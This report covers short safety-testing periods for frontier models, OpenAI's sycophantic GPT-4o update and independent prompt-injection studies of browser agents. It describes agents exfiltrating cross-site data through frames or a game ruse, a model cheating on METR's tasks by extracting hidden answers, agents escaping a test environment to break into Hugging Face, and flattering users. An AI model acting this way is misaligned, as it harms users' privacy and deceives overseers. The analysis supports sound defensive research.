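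At least one outside tester had more than a few days. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for about three weeks. It still called this "a relatively short time", according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, and expected that more effort would have led to higher scores.

The Washington Post published a similar account in 2024. OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and the team responsible for catastrophic risks squeezed its tests into one week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper.

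A member of OpenAI's testing team said that a week was enough to complete the GPT-4o tests, and that the team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. The team had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that had already been tested. This was a sensible plan because the team could report a bad result honestly without putting the launch date at risk. But the same team member conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and said, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised more time in future. The Financial Times published its report eleven months after that launch.

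### Test periods in 2026

Companies don't routinely publish how long outside testers get, but some system cards and testers' reports include it. The blogger miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from an AI model, and checked some of them by hand. The table combines some of miclchen's figures with the GPT-4 figure from the Financial Times and a newer one from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

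| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Staff and outside experts | About six months |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
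| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research, which tests for deception | 3 days |

The testers had different jobs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the developers' own staff usually had more time than outside testers. Still, the 2026 test periods were short, including Anthropic's. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks. GPT-5 came closest. METR had more time for it than for GPT-4.5, receiving it four weeks before release and spending three of those weeks testing.

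Short test periods have led testers to leave work unfinished or decline to draw conclusions. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. It found little misbehaviour in Astra, but the model's reasoning often included suspicions that it was being tested. Because of this and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that UK AISI could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. Those tests are among the most important for an assistant with access to someone's email.

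Testers also need time to check fixes. In April 2026 UK AISI spent six hours on GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many forbidden requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Skipping this check is risky because a first fix can be incomplete, as Brave found when it retested Perplexity's Comet in July 2025.

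More access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a version without safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task that Sol completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

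METR has also tried testing that isn't tied to a launch, which removes one reason to hurry. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a four-week assessment. But such an assessment covers only the models that exist at the time, and a company may release a different one soon afterwards.

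### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, about two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people who rely on the assistant emotionally or ask it about their mental health.

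OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

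The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague sense of unease. It launched the update, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it.

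The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured user approval, partly through the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to please people should do well on such a test. A longer test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, so this failure had more to do with what the company measured than with how long the test ran.

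OpenAI withdrew the update around four days after fully releasing it. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had recognised a problem that its checks before launch had missed. Late that night it changed the general instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

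OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release even when the A/B results look good, and the company promised to act on testers' judgement where it has no exact measurement. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional "alpha" stage in some cases, so that users could give feedback before launch. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations, which it had not done for this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

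These are good rules, but they depend on someone being willing to stop a launch because a colleague thinks the model feels wrong, and that is hardest to do when a rival has just released something.

### Where the pressure comes from

Between July and October 2025, four companies released assistants for the browser.

| Date in 2025 | Release |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Perplexity's Comet, for subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list |
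| July | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent |
| 26 August | Anthropic's pilot of Claude in Chrome, for 1,000 subscribers |
| September | Google's Gemini in Chrome, without an agent at first |
| 2 October | Comet, free for everyone |
| 21 October | OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, worldwide on Mac |

Atlas launched 104 days after Comet and 19 days after Comet became free. The dates suggest a race but don't prove one, because models had recently become good enough to operate a browser and several companies might have finished at about the same time anyway. Companies also responded differently. Google held back its agent until January 2026, and Anthropic kept its first group of users very small. The Financial Times' sources did link OpenAI's testing to competition, saying the company wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

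A fixed date puts a different pressure on testers, because a company can give them more time only by breaking a public or internal commitment. GPT-4o is the clearest example. Microsoft likewise tied Recall to the day its new computers went on sale, and postponed the feature only after researchers had shown how easily a thief could copy its data. Apple announced its new Siri at a June conference, then faced lawsuits and withdrew an advertisement after delaying it.

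The evidence about investors is more circumstantial. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion in the same month as the Financial Times report. A valuation that high depends on rapid growth, and OpenAI grows by releasing new models. But nobody has published evidence that an investor asked for shorter tests.

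In April 2025, OpenAI also added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles the risk of catastrophic harm. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause covers dangers such as biological weapons, so it doesn't directly affect tests for prompt injection.

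The clause is defensible because one company's caution achieves less once the same danger is available elsewhere. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would influence the standard for the rest. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause, and in August 2026 it made its safeguards stricter.

### Why early release pays

*Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), an economics paper by Arora, Caulkins and Telang, models a software company that can either fix flaws before release or sell the product sooner and patch it afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for ten million, and each extra copy costs almost nothing to distribute. When patches are this cheap, the company gains by releasing earlier with more flaws, and the incentive grows with the size of the market.

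Assistants suit this approach because their makers can fix them remotely, while a carmaker would have to recall every car. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, and Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot on its own servers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. A company could release its assistant now or test it for eight more weeks. Releasing now would bring in $40 million during those weeks, and for simplicity the example assumes the early release is worth the same amount to society. The extra testing would find a serious flaw. Without it, attackers exploit the flaw before the company patches it for $1 million, and 20,000 people lose $3,000 each, or $60 million in total.

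Suppose the company bears 20% of the harm, through refunds, legal costs and lost customers. Its gain from releasing now, in millions of dollars, is

40 − 1 − (0.2 × 60) = 27,

so it releases now. Counting everyone's losses, the result is

40 − 1 − 60 = −21.

The early release leaves the company $27 million better off and costs its users $48 million. The company would wait only if it had to bear more than 65% of the harm, or $39 million of the $60 million total. The share that companies actually bear may be well below that, because Anthropic and Google both tell users that the user is responsible for what the agent does.

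If the product were a car and the company had to repair 500,000 of them at $200 each, the recall would cost $100 million. The company would then delay the release, even though it bore only a fifth of the harm.

Now add a rival that is already on the market. Suppose that waiting would cost the company another $30 million, because some customers would choose the rival and never come back. Even if a court made the company pay for all the harm, it would still gain

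40 + 30 − 1 − 60 = 9.

So the company would release now. Society is still $21 million worse off, because the extra $30 million only moves from one company to another. Making companies pay for harm is a good remedy when their users would otherwise bear it, but it may not be enough when companies are racing to release.

If people instead valued those eight weeks at $70 million, perhaps because the assistant helped disabled users who can't easily operate a browser, early release would be right despite the attacks. The calculation also measures all harm in money, although a patch can't make an email private again once an attacker has read it.

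### Whether automation makes up for lost time

OpenAI defends its shorter test periods by saying that software now does much of the testing. If that's right, comparing the number of days is misleading, because a week in 2026 could include more testing than six months did in 2023.

OpenAI does a large amount of automated testing. For Astra, it estimated that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. That would take one chip almost 23 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in 20 hours. The full effort was larger, because the estimate leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. Four private red-teaming companies then attacked Astra's safeguards and were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's threshold for severity. OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas had earlier found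 strategies that people had missed.

Using thousands of chips can't speed up all of the work. Somebody has to think of a danger before software can test for it, and OpenAI had not yet made a test for sycophancy part of its launch process. Its automated tests of GPT-4o looked good, although a few people noticed that something seemed wrong. Laboratory studies, in which people try to carry out experiments with a model's help, take as long as the experiments do. OpenAI wrote that more of these studies might still change its assessment of Astra's biological risk, which it had set at a cautious level in the meantime.

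Experts took six hours to find a serious jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that OpenAI's own testing had either missed or not fixed. This counts against relying on automation, but it also suggests that a short test can be worth more than a long one if the right people run it.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing when it found each serious flaw, and whether a person or a program found it. If testers had almost stopped finding flaws by the end of a one-week test, another seven weeks would probably have added little, but if they were still finding several a day, the company stopped too early. OpenAI could also rerun its automated tests on the old version to see whether they catch the flaws that came to light after release.

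Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches, and the same method works for flaws. Suppose an automated search finds 30 serious flaws, a separate team of people finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The software found 12 of the people's 20, or 60%, so its 30 are probably about 60% of the total, which gives

30 / 0.6 = 50 flaws.

The two lists together contain 38 flaws, leaving about 12 that nobody has found. The real number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the easy flaws first, which inflates the overlap between the lists. Even so, readers could learn much more about a release from an estimate like this than from the number of days or GPU-hours spent testing it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the figures needed to make one.

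### Calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI slowed its work. During a security test its agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level at which its framework requires safeguards even during development.

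OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. So a company under strong competitive pressure can slow down when it is worried enough.

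Despite the pause, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It began with a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", which left little time to learn from the first group.

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared a set of safety requirements. He also wanted governments, international bodies or outside auditors to enforce rules that companies now set for themselves.

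Pachocki was writing about training more powerful models, and didn't ask for longer tests of browser agents. But shared requirements would address the problem at the end of the example above. If every company has to wait eight weeks, none loses customers worth $30 million to a rival by waiting, and making companies pay for harm can work again.

Pachocki also gave the best argument against slowing down, that defenders will need powerful models to protect people from other AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular because its answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI. Giving defenders new models well before the public could reconcile the two positions, but Astra's public release came only days after its limited one.

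The US government objected for a different reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two days after the essay that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. This is a better argument against a long halt in training than against longer tests. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek said its newest model was three to six months behind the leading models. Four more weeks of testing would use up part of that lead, but the loss wouldn't have to grow with every release, because a company can train its next model while it tests the current one.

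Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused technology companies of calling for restraint in public while paying lobbyists to prevent it. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Pachocki wants outside auditors to help enforce the rules, so OpenAI's position on the next such bill will be better evidence of its intentions than another essay.

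## Independent tests of several products

Each developer chooses its own attacks and measure of success, so its results are hard to compare with a rival's. Independent researchers can run the same test on several products, but they usually have less access and make fewer attempts than the developer, and some sell security products.

### What seven browsers let their agents read

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the assistants in seven browsers and presented the results in April. They wanted to know what an attacker could reach after a successful prompt injection, not how often injections succeed.

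The testers built web pages about an invented person called Alice, each naming different animals she likes. Some of the pages contained a frame, which displays a second page inside the first and is a common way to show adverts. If the outer page mentioned cats and the framed page horses, an assistant that listed both must have read both pages. If the two pages came from different sites, the browser's same-origin policy would stop an ordinary script from reading both.

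| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Types into pages | Reads a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode, logged in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The table shows how permissions and risk are linked. To steal data this way, an attacker needs an assistant that can read the private page, obeys the hidden instruction and can send the data somewhere. The browser's permissions determine whether the assistant can read and send data. The assistants in the first four products could do both, so the user's protection depended on the model refusing to obey. Firefox's assistant received a page's text only when the user pressed a button to summarise it,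 with no indication that the page contained a frame. It was the least risky of the seven and also the least capable, as the University of Washington pointed out.

Some products were strict in only some respects. Copilot ignored frames, but it was the only assistant that read other open tabs from different sites without asking. It couldn't act on pages, so an attacker would have had more trouble getting the data out. Claude in Chrome, an extension with access to every site, could run its own code inside any page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner specifically cautioned users against it for that reason.

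The working attack was on Atlas, where a test page got the agent to summarise a frame from another site and enter the summary in a form that sent it to the researchers' server. The attack also worked in reverse, with a frame stealing content from the page around it. This version is more worrying because many sites show third-party adverts, so an advert beside someone's email could in principle steal the email. The first version is more limited, since banks and similar sites usually don't let other sites display them in a frame.

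The researchers deliberately used very simple injections, and the agents in Chrome, Comet and Claude's extension refused to follow them. For those three products, the study found an opening that a better attack might use, but no working attack. A "no" in the table may mean that an assistant declined to do something it was technically able to do, though the researchers tried at least three times before recording a "no".

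Another risk doesn't depend on prompt injection. When asked near the end of the tests what animals Alice liked, Comet combined facts from pages it had read on different sites. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site with a false phone number, Comet might have repeated the number later, and the user couldn't have seen where it came from.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every company more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. According to the paper, Perplexity hadn't replied either, but the university later said Perplexity had declined the report. OpenAI declined it because the researchers didn't have a complete prompt injection attack.

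OpenAI's reason makes some sense for a company that has to sort through many reports. But CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined a prompt injection with two flaws that at first looked useless. A company that waits for outsiders to supply every part of an attack will learn about weak designs later than it could have.

Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research, and Microsoft's browser was among the safer ones tested. However, the researchers published their test pages and prompts, so a rival who doubts the result can repeat the tests.

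### How often private data crossed between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often an agent leaks data, which the University of Washington study did not measure.

In the main test, a user asks the agent to do something on a private site, such as a bank, and then something else on a public one, such as Reddit. The agent's history still contains the private data when the agent reaches the public site, where an attacker has planted an instruction to write that data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted. The researchers paired ten kinds of private site with five kinds of public one, mostly using imitation pages filled with invented data.

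They ran three open-source agents 100 times on each of the 50 pairings. They had to operate Atlas and Comet by hand, so each pairing got only three runs. The totals below are sums of the published results.

| Product and model | Runs with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 of 150 | 67% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 | 99 of 150 | 66% |
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 of 150 | 61% |

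With 150 runs, each rate could be off by about eight percentage points by chance, so the table doesn't show which product is safer. But all three rates are high. Comet had refused to follow the University of Washington's plain instruction, but here it gave away private data in most runs. The attacks in SOPBench were written to look like a natural part of each page, which probably explains much of the difference.

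Results also varied by type of public site, with Atlas leaking data in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages. An attacker who makes a form controls everything on it, and a form that asks for personal details looks normal.

Wang and colleagues also found violations without an attacker, but only in a narrow situation. They tested one open-source browser, BrowserOS, on public pages that displayed a private page in a frame. When asked to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box, the agent included the private data every time. The researchers found no violations when the agent visited the two sites one after the other without an attack. Most sensitive sites refuse to appear in other sites' frames, so this mistake should be much rarer in practice than in the test.

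### The cost of SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence for BrowserOS that labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. If the agent produces something new, such as an average of figures from a bank statement, the language model identifies which labelled text the agent used, and the result gets the same labels. Before the agent types any text into a page, the browser compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If they differ, the browser stops and asks the user.

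SOPGuard cut violations to zero on the benchmark and had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agent completed. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, or about 1.2 to 3.5 seconds on a one-minute task. SOPGuard's extra calls to the language model also cost money.

The main drawback for users is probably having to answer the agent's questions. An agent copying a flight time from an email to a calendar on another site would have to ask first, even though the user had just requested it. This is better than forbidding the transfer, but if people get used to dismissing the questions, the protection will be weaker in practice than in the benchmark.

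SOPGuard isn't quite a fixed rule either, because a model assigns some of the labels. Wang and colleagues attacked the labelling directly and raised the violation rate only slightly. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist and that weaker models make more labelling mistakes.

They also tested whether existing detectors could find the planted instructions. Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the malicious pages, depending on the kind of site, compared with about 16% in Perplexity's own test. It also wrongly flagged between 7% and 39% of clean pages. The other four detectors either missed many attacks or raised many false alarms.

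### The public contest

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 is the largest of these tests, with about 272,000 attempted attacks. Contestants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They didn't know which model they were attacking, so a company's reputation couldn't deter them. The scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

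The headline rates count only attacks that stayed hidden, so they leave out those that did the damage but were revealed in the agent's reply. Some scenarios had further conditions, such as that the reply mislead the user about what the agent had done. Dziemian and colleagues also reported the share of harmful actions that passed the check on the reply. Dividing the headline rate by that share roughly estimates how often each model did what the attacker wanted, whether or not the reply revealed it.

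| Model | Headline attack success rate | Harmful actions that passed the check on the reply | Harmful actions per attempt, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |

Opus 4.5 was thus manipulated at about four times its headline rate. Its replies usually gave some sign of the manipulation, which helps a user who can still undo the damage but is little help if the agent has already sent someone's tax documents to a stranger.

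Operating a computer through its screen is the closest of the three settings to using a browser. Attacks in that setting succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% against Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of 37 scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests its product with attacks collected from weaker models could therefore get a very good result that is little evidence of security. In the same replay, 16% of the attacks worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

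The contest was less independent than the two university studies. Anthropic proposed it, several AI companies helped design it, and Gray Swan, which ran it, sells red-teaming services. Government institutes in the UK and the US also took part and received the full data. The results don't obviously favour the organisers' partners, since every model failed, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

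### LayerX's test of six products

In June 2026 LayerX published a proof-of-concept attack that worked on all six products the company tested: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. A malicious web page got the agent to play a game with its own rules. As one step of the game, the agent fetched login details from a site where the user was logged in and gave them to the attacker. None of the agents objected. The login details were in a harmless test file.

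LayerX had reported the attack to the companies between five and eight months earlier.

| Product | Date of report | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Perplexity closed the report without acting |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | OpenAI fixed it |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Anthropic's patch failed |

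LayerX is the only source for these outcomes. Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* repeat them, but neither includes a reply from any of the companies. LayerX also has a commercial interest in the subject. It published *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (2026) on its website beside the name of its "AI & Browser Security Platform".

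The "six out of six" result is also weaker evidence of how often the attack works than it seems, because LayerX gave no success rates and didn't say how many versions it had tried. If each version had an independent 5% chance of working on a given product, a tester who tried 50 of them would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. An attack that usually fails could therefore still be reported as a success. LayerX recommends that agents ask before reading data from a logged-in account, which is good advice whatever the odds, since playing a game is a poor reason to open someone's private files.

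Attackers can use a browser extension instead of a web page. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a single malicious extension could hijack the AI features of five products. Google and Microsoft have issued patches, according to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026).

### Harmful requests from the user

All of these studies concern outsiders attacking the user. BrowserART, a test suite that researchers at Scale AI and elsewhere presented in 2025, covers users who ask an agent to do something harmful. Its 100 browser tasks, such as sending abusive messages or committing fraud, mostly take place on imitation websites.

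Researchers found that models which refused a harmful request in a chat window often attempted it when operating a browser. When people reworded the requests to get round refusals, an agent using GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and one using o1-preview attempted 63. These attempts didn't necessarily succeed, and agents at the time were clumsy. A likely explanation is that developers had mostly trained the models to refuse in conversations, where a harmful request looks quite different from a series of clicks.

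Both models are long out of date, so the numbers are only of historical interest. OS-Harm, a later benchmark from 2025 for agents that operate a whole desktop, found that models such as o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied with many requests for deliberate misuse.

The most recent evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 resisted prompt injection well but was comparatively poor at refusing malicious users when tested without its usual safeguards, so progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. An independent test that gave current browser agents the same set of harmful tasks, with their safeguards on, would be useful.

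### Why these results differ from the companies' own

In August 2026, Anthropic reported attack success rates at or near zero for Claude in Chrome. LayerX had already attacked the same extension successfully, and SOPBench recorded attack success rates above 60% for two other browsers. These results can all be correct because the tests differed in many ways.

| Test | What the researchers tested | Attacks | What counted |
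|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | Released browsers, early 2026 | Deliberately simple | What the agent could read and do |
| SOPBench | Atlas, Comet and three open-source agents | Written to suit each page | Exact private data written on another site |
| Public contest | Models from 2025, with vendors' filters off | Written by contestants who could see the conversation | Harmful action, with no sign of it in the reply |
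| LayerX | Released products, October 2025 to January 2026 | One demonstration | Login details reached the attacker |

The strength of the attacks probably matters most. Comet's results in the two university studies and Anthropic's retest of Opus 4.5 with better attacks show how much can depend on an attack's wording. Outside testers may also use attacks that the company hasn't trained its model against, but they rarely get to try thousands of attacks.

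The choice of denominator can change a success rate a great deal. Contestants made 271,588 attempts but submitted only 67,634 for judging, usually the ones that looked promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts and 12.8% of the submissions, and a company could honestly publish either figure.

Differences in safeguards can bias the comparison in either direction. The contest's organisers asked companies to switch off the filters they normally run around their models, so its rates should be higher than those of a finished product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Claude in Chrome in a setting that let it act without asking, which was a setting users had to choose at the time.

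Published results are also biased, because security companies have little reason to write about products that resisted their attacks, and developers have little reason to publish tests that their own products failed badly. The university studies are more useful here because they ran a fixed list of tests and reported the results for every product, including the refusals.

Independent results also go out of date quickly. Three of these studies include Atlas, a browser that OpenAI closed in August 2026, and Anthropic released the current version of its Chrome safeguards after LayerX's test. But the University of Washington's test pages and SOPBench's code are public, so anyone with a subscription and a few days could run them on current products.

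## Attacks and harm recorded after release

In the SOPBench tests, Atlas and Comet gave away private data in more than 60% of runs. Yet as of early December 2026, the public record contains hardly any confirmed cases of people or companies losing data or money because someone hijacked their browser or phone assistant, and many of the attacks in news reports had no real victims.

### Four kinds of evidence

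A proof of concept shows that an attack can work, at least for the researchers who built it. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes one in which researchers hid instructions in encrypted text and got the assistant Grok to give up a user's chats and location. Such demonstrations are very common. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Claude's Chrome extension was among the targets.

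Other flaws are real weaknesses in a released product that the company fixed before any known attack. Examples include EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the flaw in how Gemini handled message notifications. Such flaws are also common, partly because researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish. But whether an attack is known depends on how well the company can search its own records, so "no known attack" is a weaker claim than "no attack".

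An attack in the wild is one that somebody other than a researcher has tried. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This proves that someone attempted the attack, but not that any agent paid. Researchers now find thousands of hidden instructions on the web, though few are this hostile and most are crude.

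Evidence of confirmed harm, where an identifiable person or firm lost something, is the rarest kind. The best-documented case from 2026 involved Meta's support assistant, and the attackers did not need a prompt injection.

### The Meta AI incident

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI assistant to help people solve account problems on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). It was a customer support tool rather than part of a phone or browser, but like many browser agents, it could act on someone's account. A person locked out of Instagram could ask it to email them a password reset link.

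The system should have rejected any email address that didn't belong to the account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that a bug left out this check, so attackers could receive reset links for other people's accounts. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta had advertised in December that its systems were better than ever at recognising familiar devices and locations. Attackers avoided the location check by faking their locations, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*.

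Attackers gained control of whole accounts, which potentially gave them access to private messages, phone numbers, dates of birth and linked services. Meta wrote that it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed". Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images and messages also briefly appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant.

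Meta reported in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. That is an average of about 460 accounts a day over 44 days, although the attacks may well have been concentrated near the end. The total is an upper bound. SecurityWeek explained that Meta counted accounts that had no two-factor authentication, had their passwords reset through the tool and were probably entered by attackers, but the real owners may have made some of those resets. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a much higher figure, but the official filing is the better source.

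The start date is less certain. Tangermann reported that Telegram messages seen by the news site 404 Media suggested the flaw had existed for several months, which would be longer than 44 days.

Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled all the tool's outstanding reset links and required a security check on affected accounts. It promised to fix the missing check in the tool before bringing it back, and to review similar recovery systems across its other services. In *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Whittaker (2026) noted reports that hijacks were continuing several days later.

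### Whether testing would have caught it

Ordinary testing before release should have caught this bug if it already existed. A tester only had to request a reset link for a test account, give an address that didn't belong to that account, and see whether the link arrived. Unlike a prompt injection that works only occasionally, a missing check should show up on the first try.

The tester would have had to try the whole product, though. Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. Someone who tested only the language model would have seen it pass on a request, as it was meant to. Red teaming for prompt injection could also have missed the problem, because the attackers asked openly for what they wanted. Meta's distinction may be accurate, but it makes little difference to the person who lost the account, since the assistant and the recovery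 system were one product to them.

Meta's letter doesn't describe how the company tested the tool. Perhaps nobody tested this case, or perhaps a later code change introduced the bug, in which case Meta needed to repeat its tests after each update. No reset links should have gone to unknown addresses, so a simple automatic alarm could also have limited the harm by going off on the first day instead of the 44th.

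### Hidden instructions on public web pages

Most measurements of real-world prompt injection use Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of billions of web pages. Google searched several snapshots for known injection phrases, used Gemini to sort the matches by intent, and then checked them by hand. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

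The injections Google found included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions for AI systems to go away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude and often looked like experiments. Google didn't see significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but without a starting number, the increase doesn't show how many there were.

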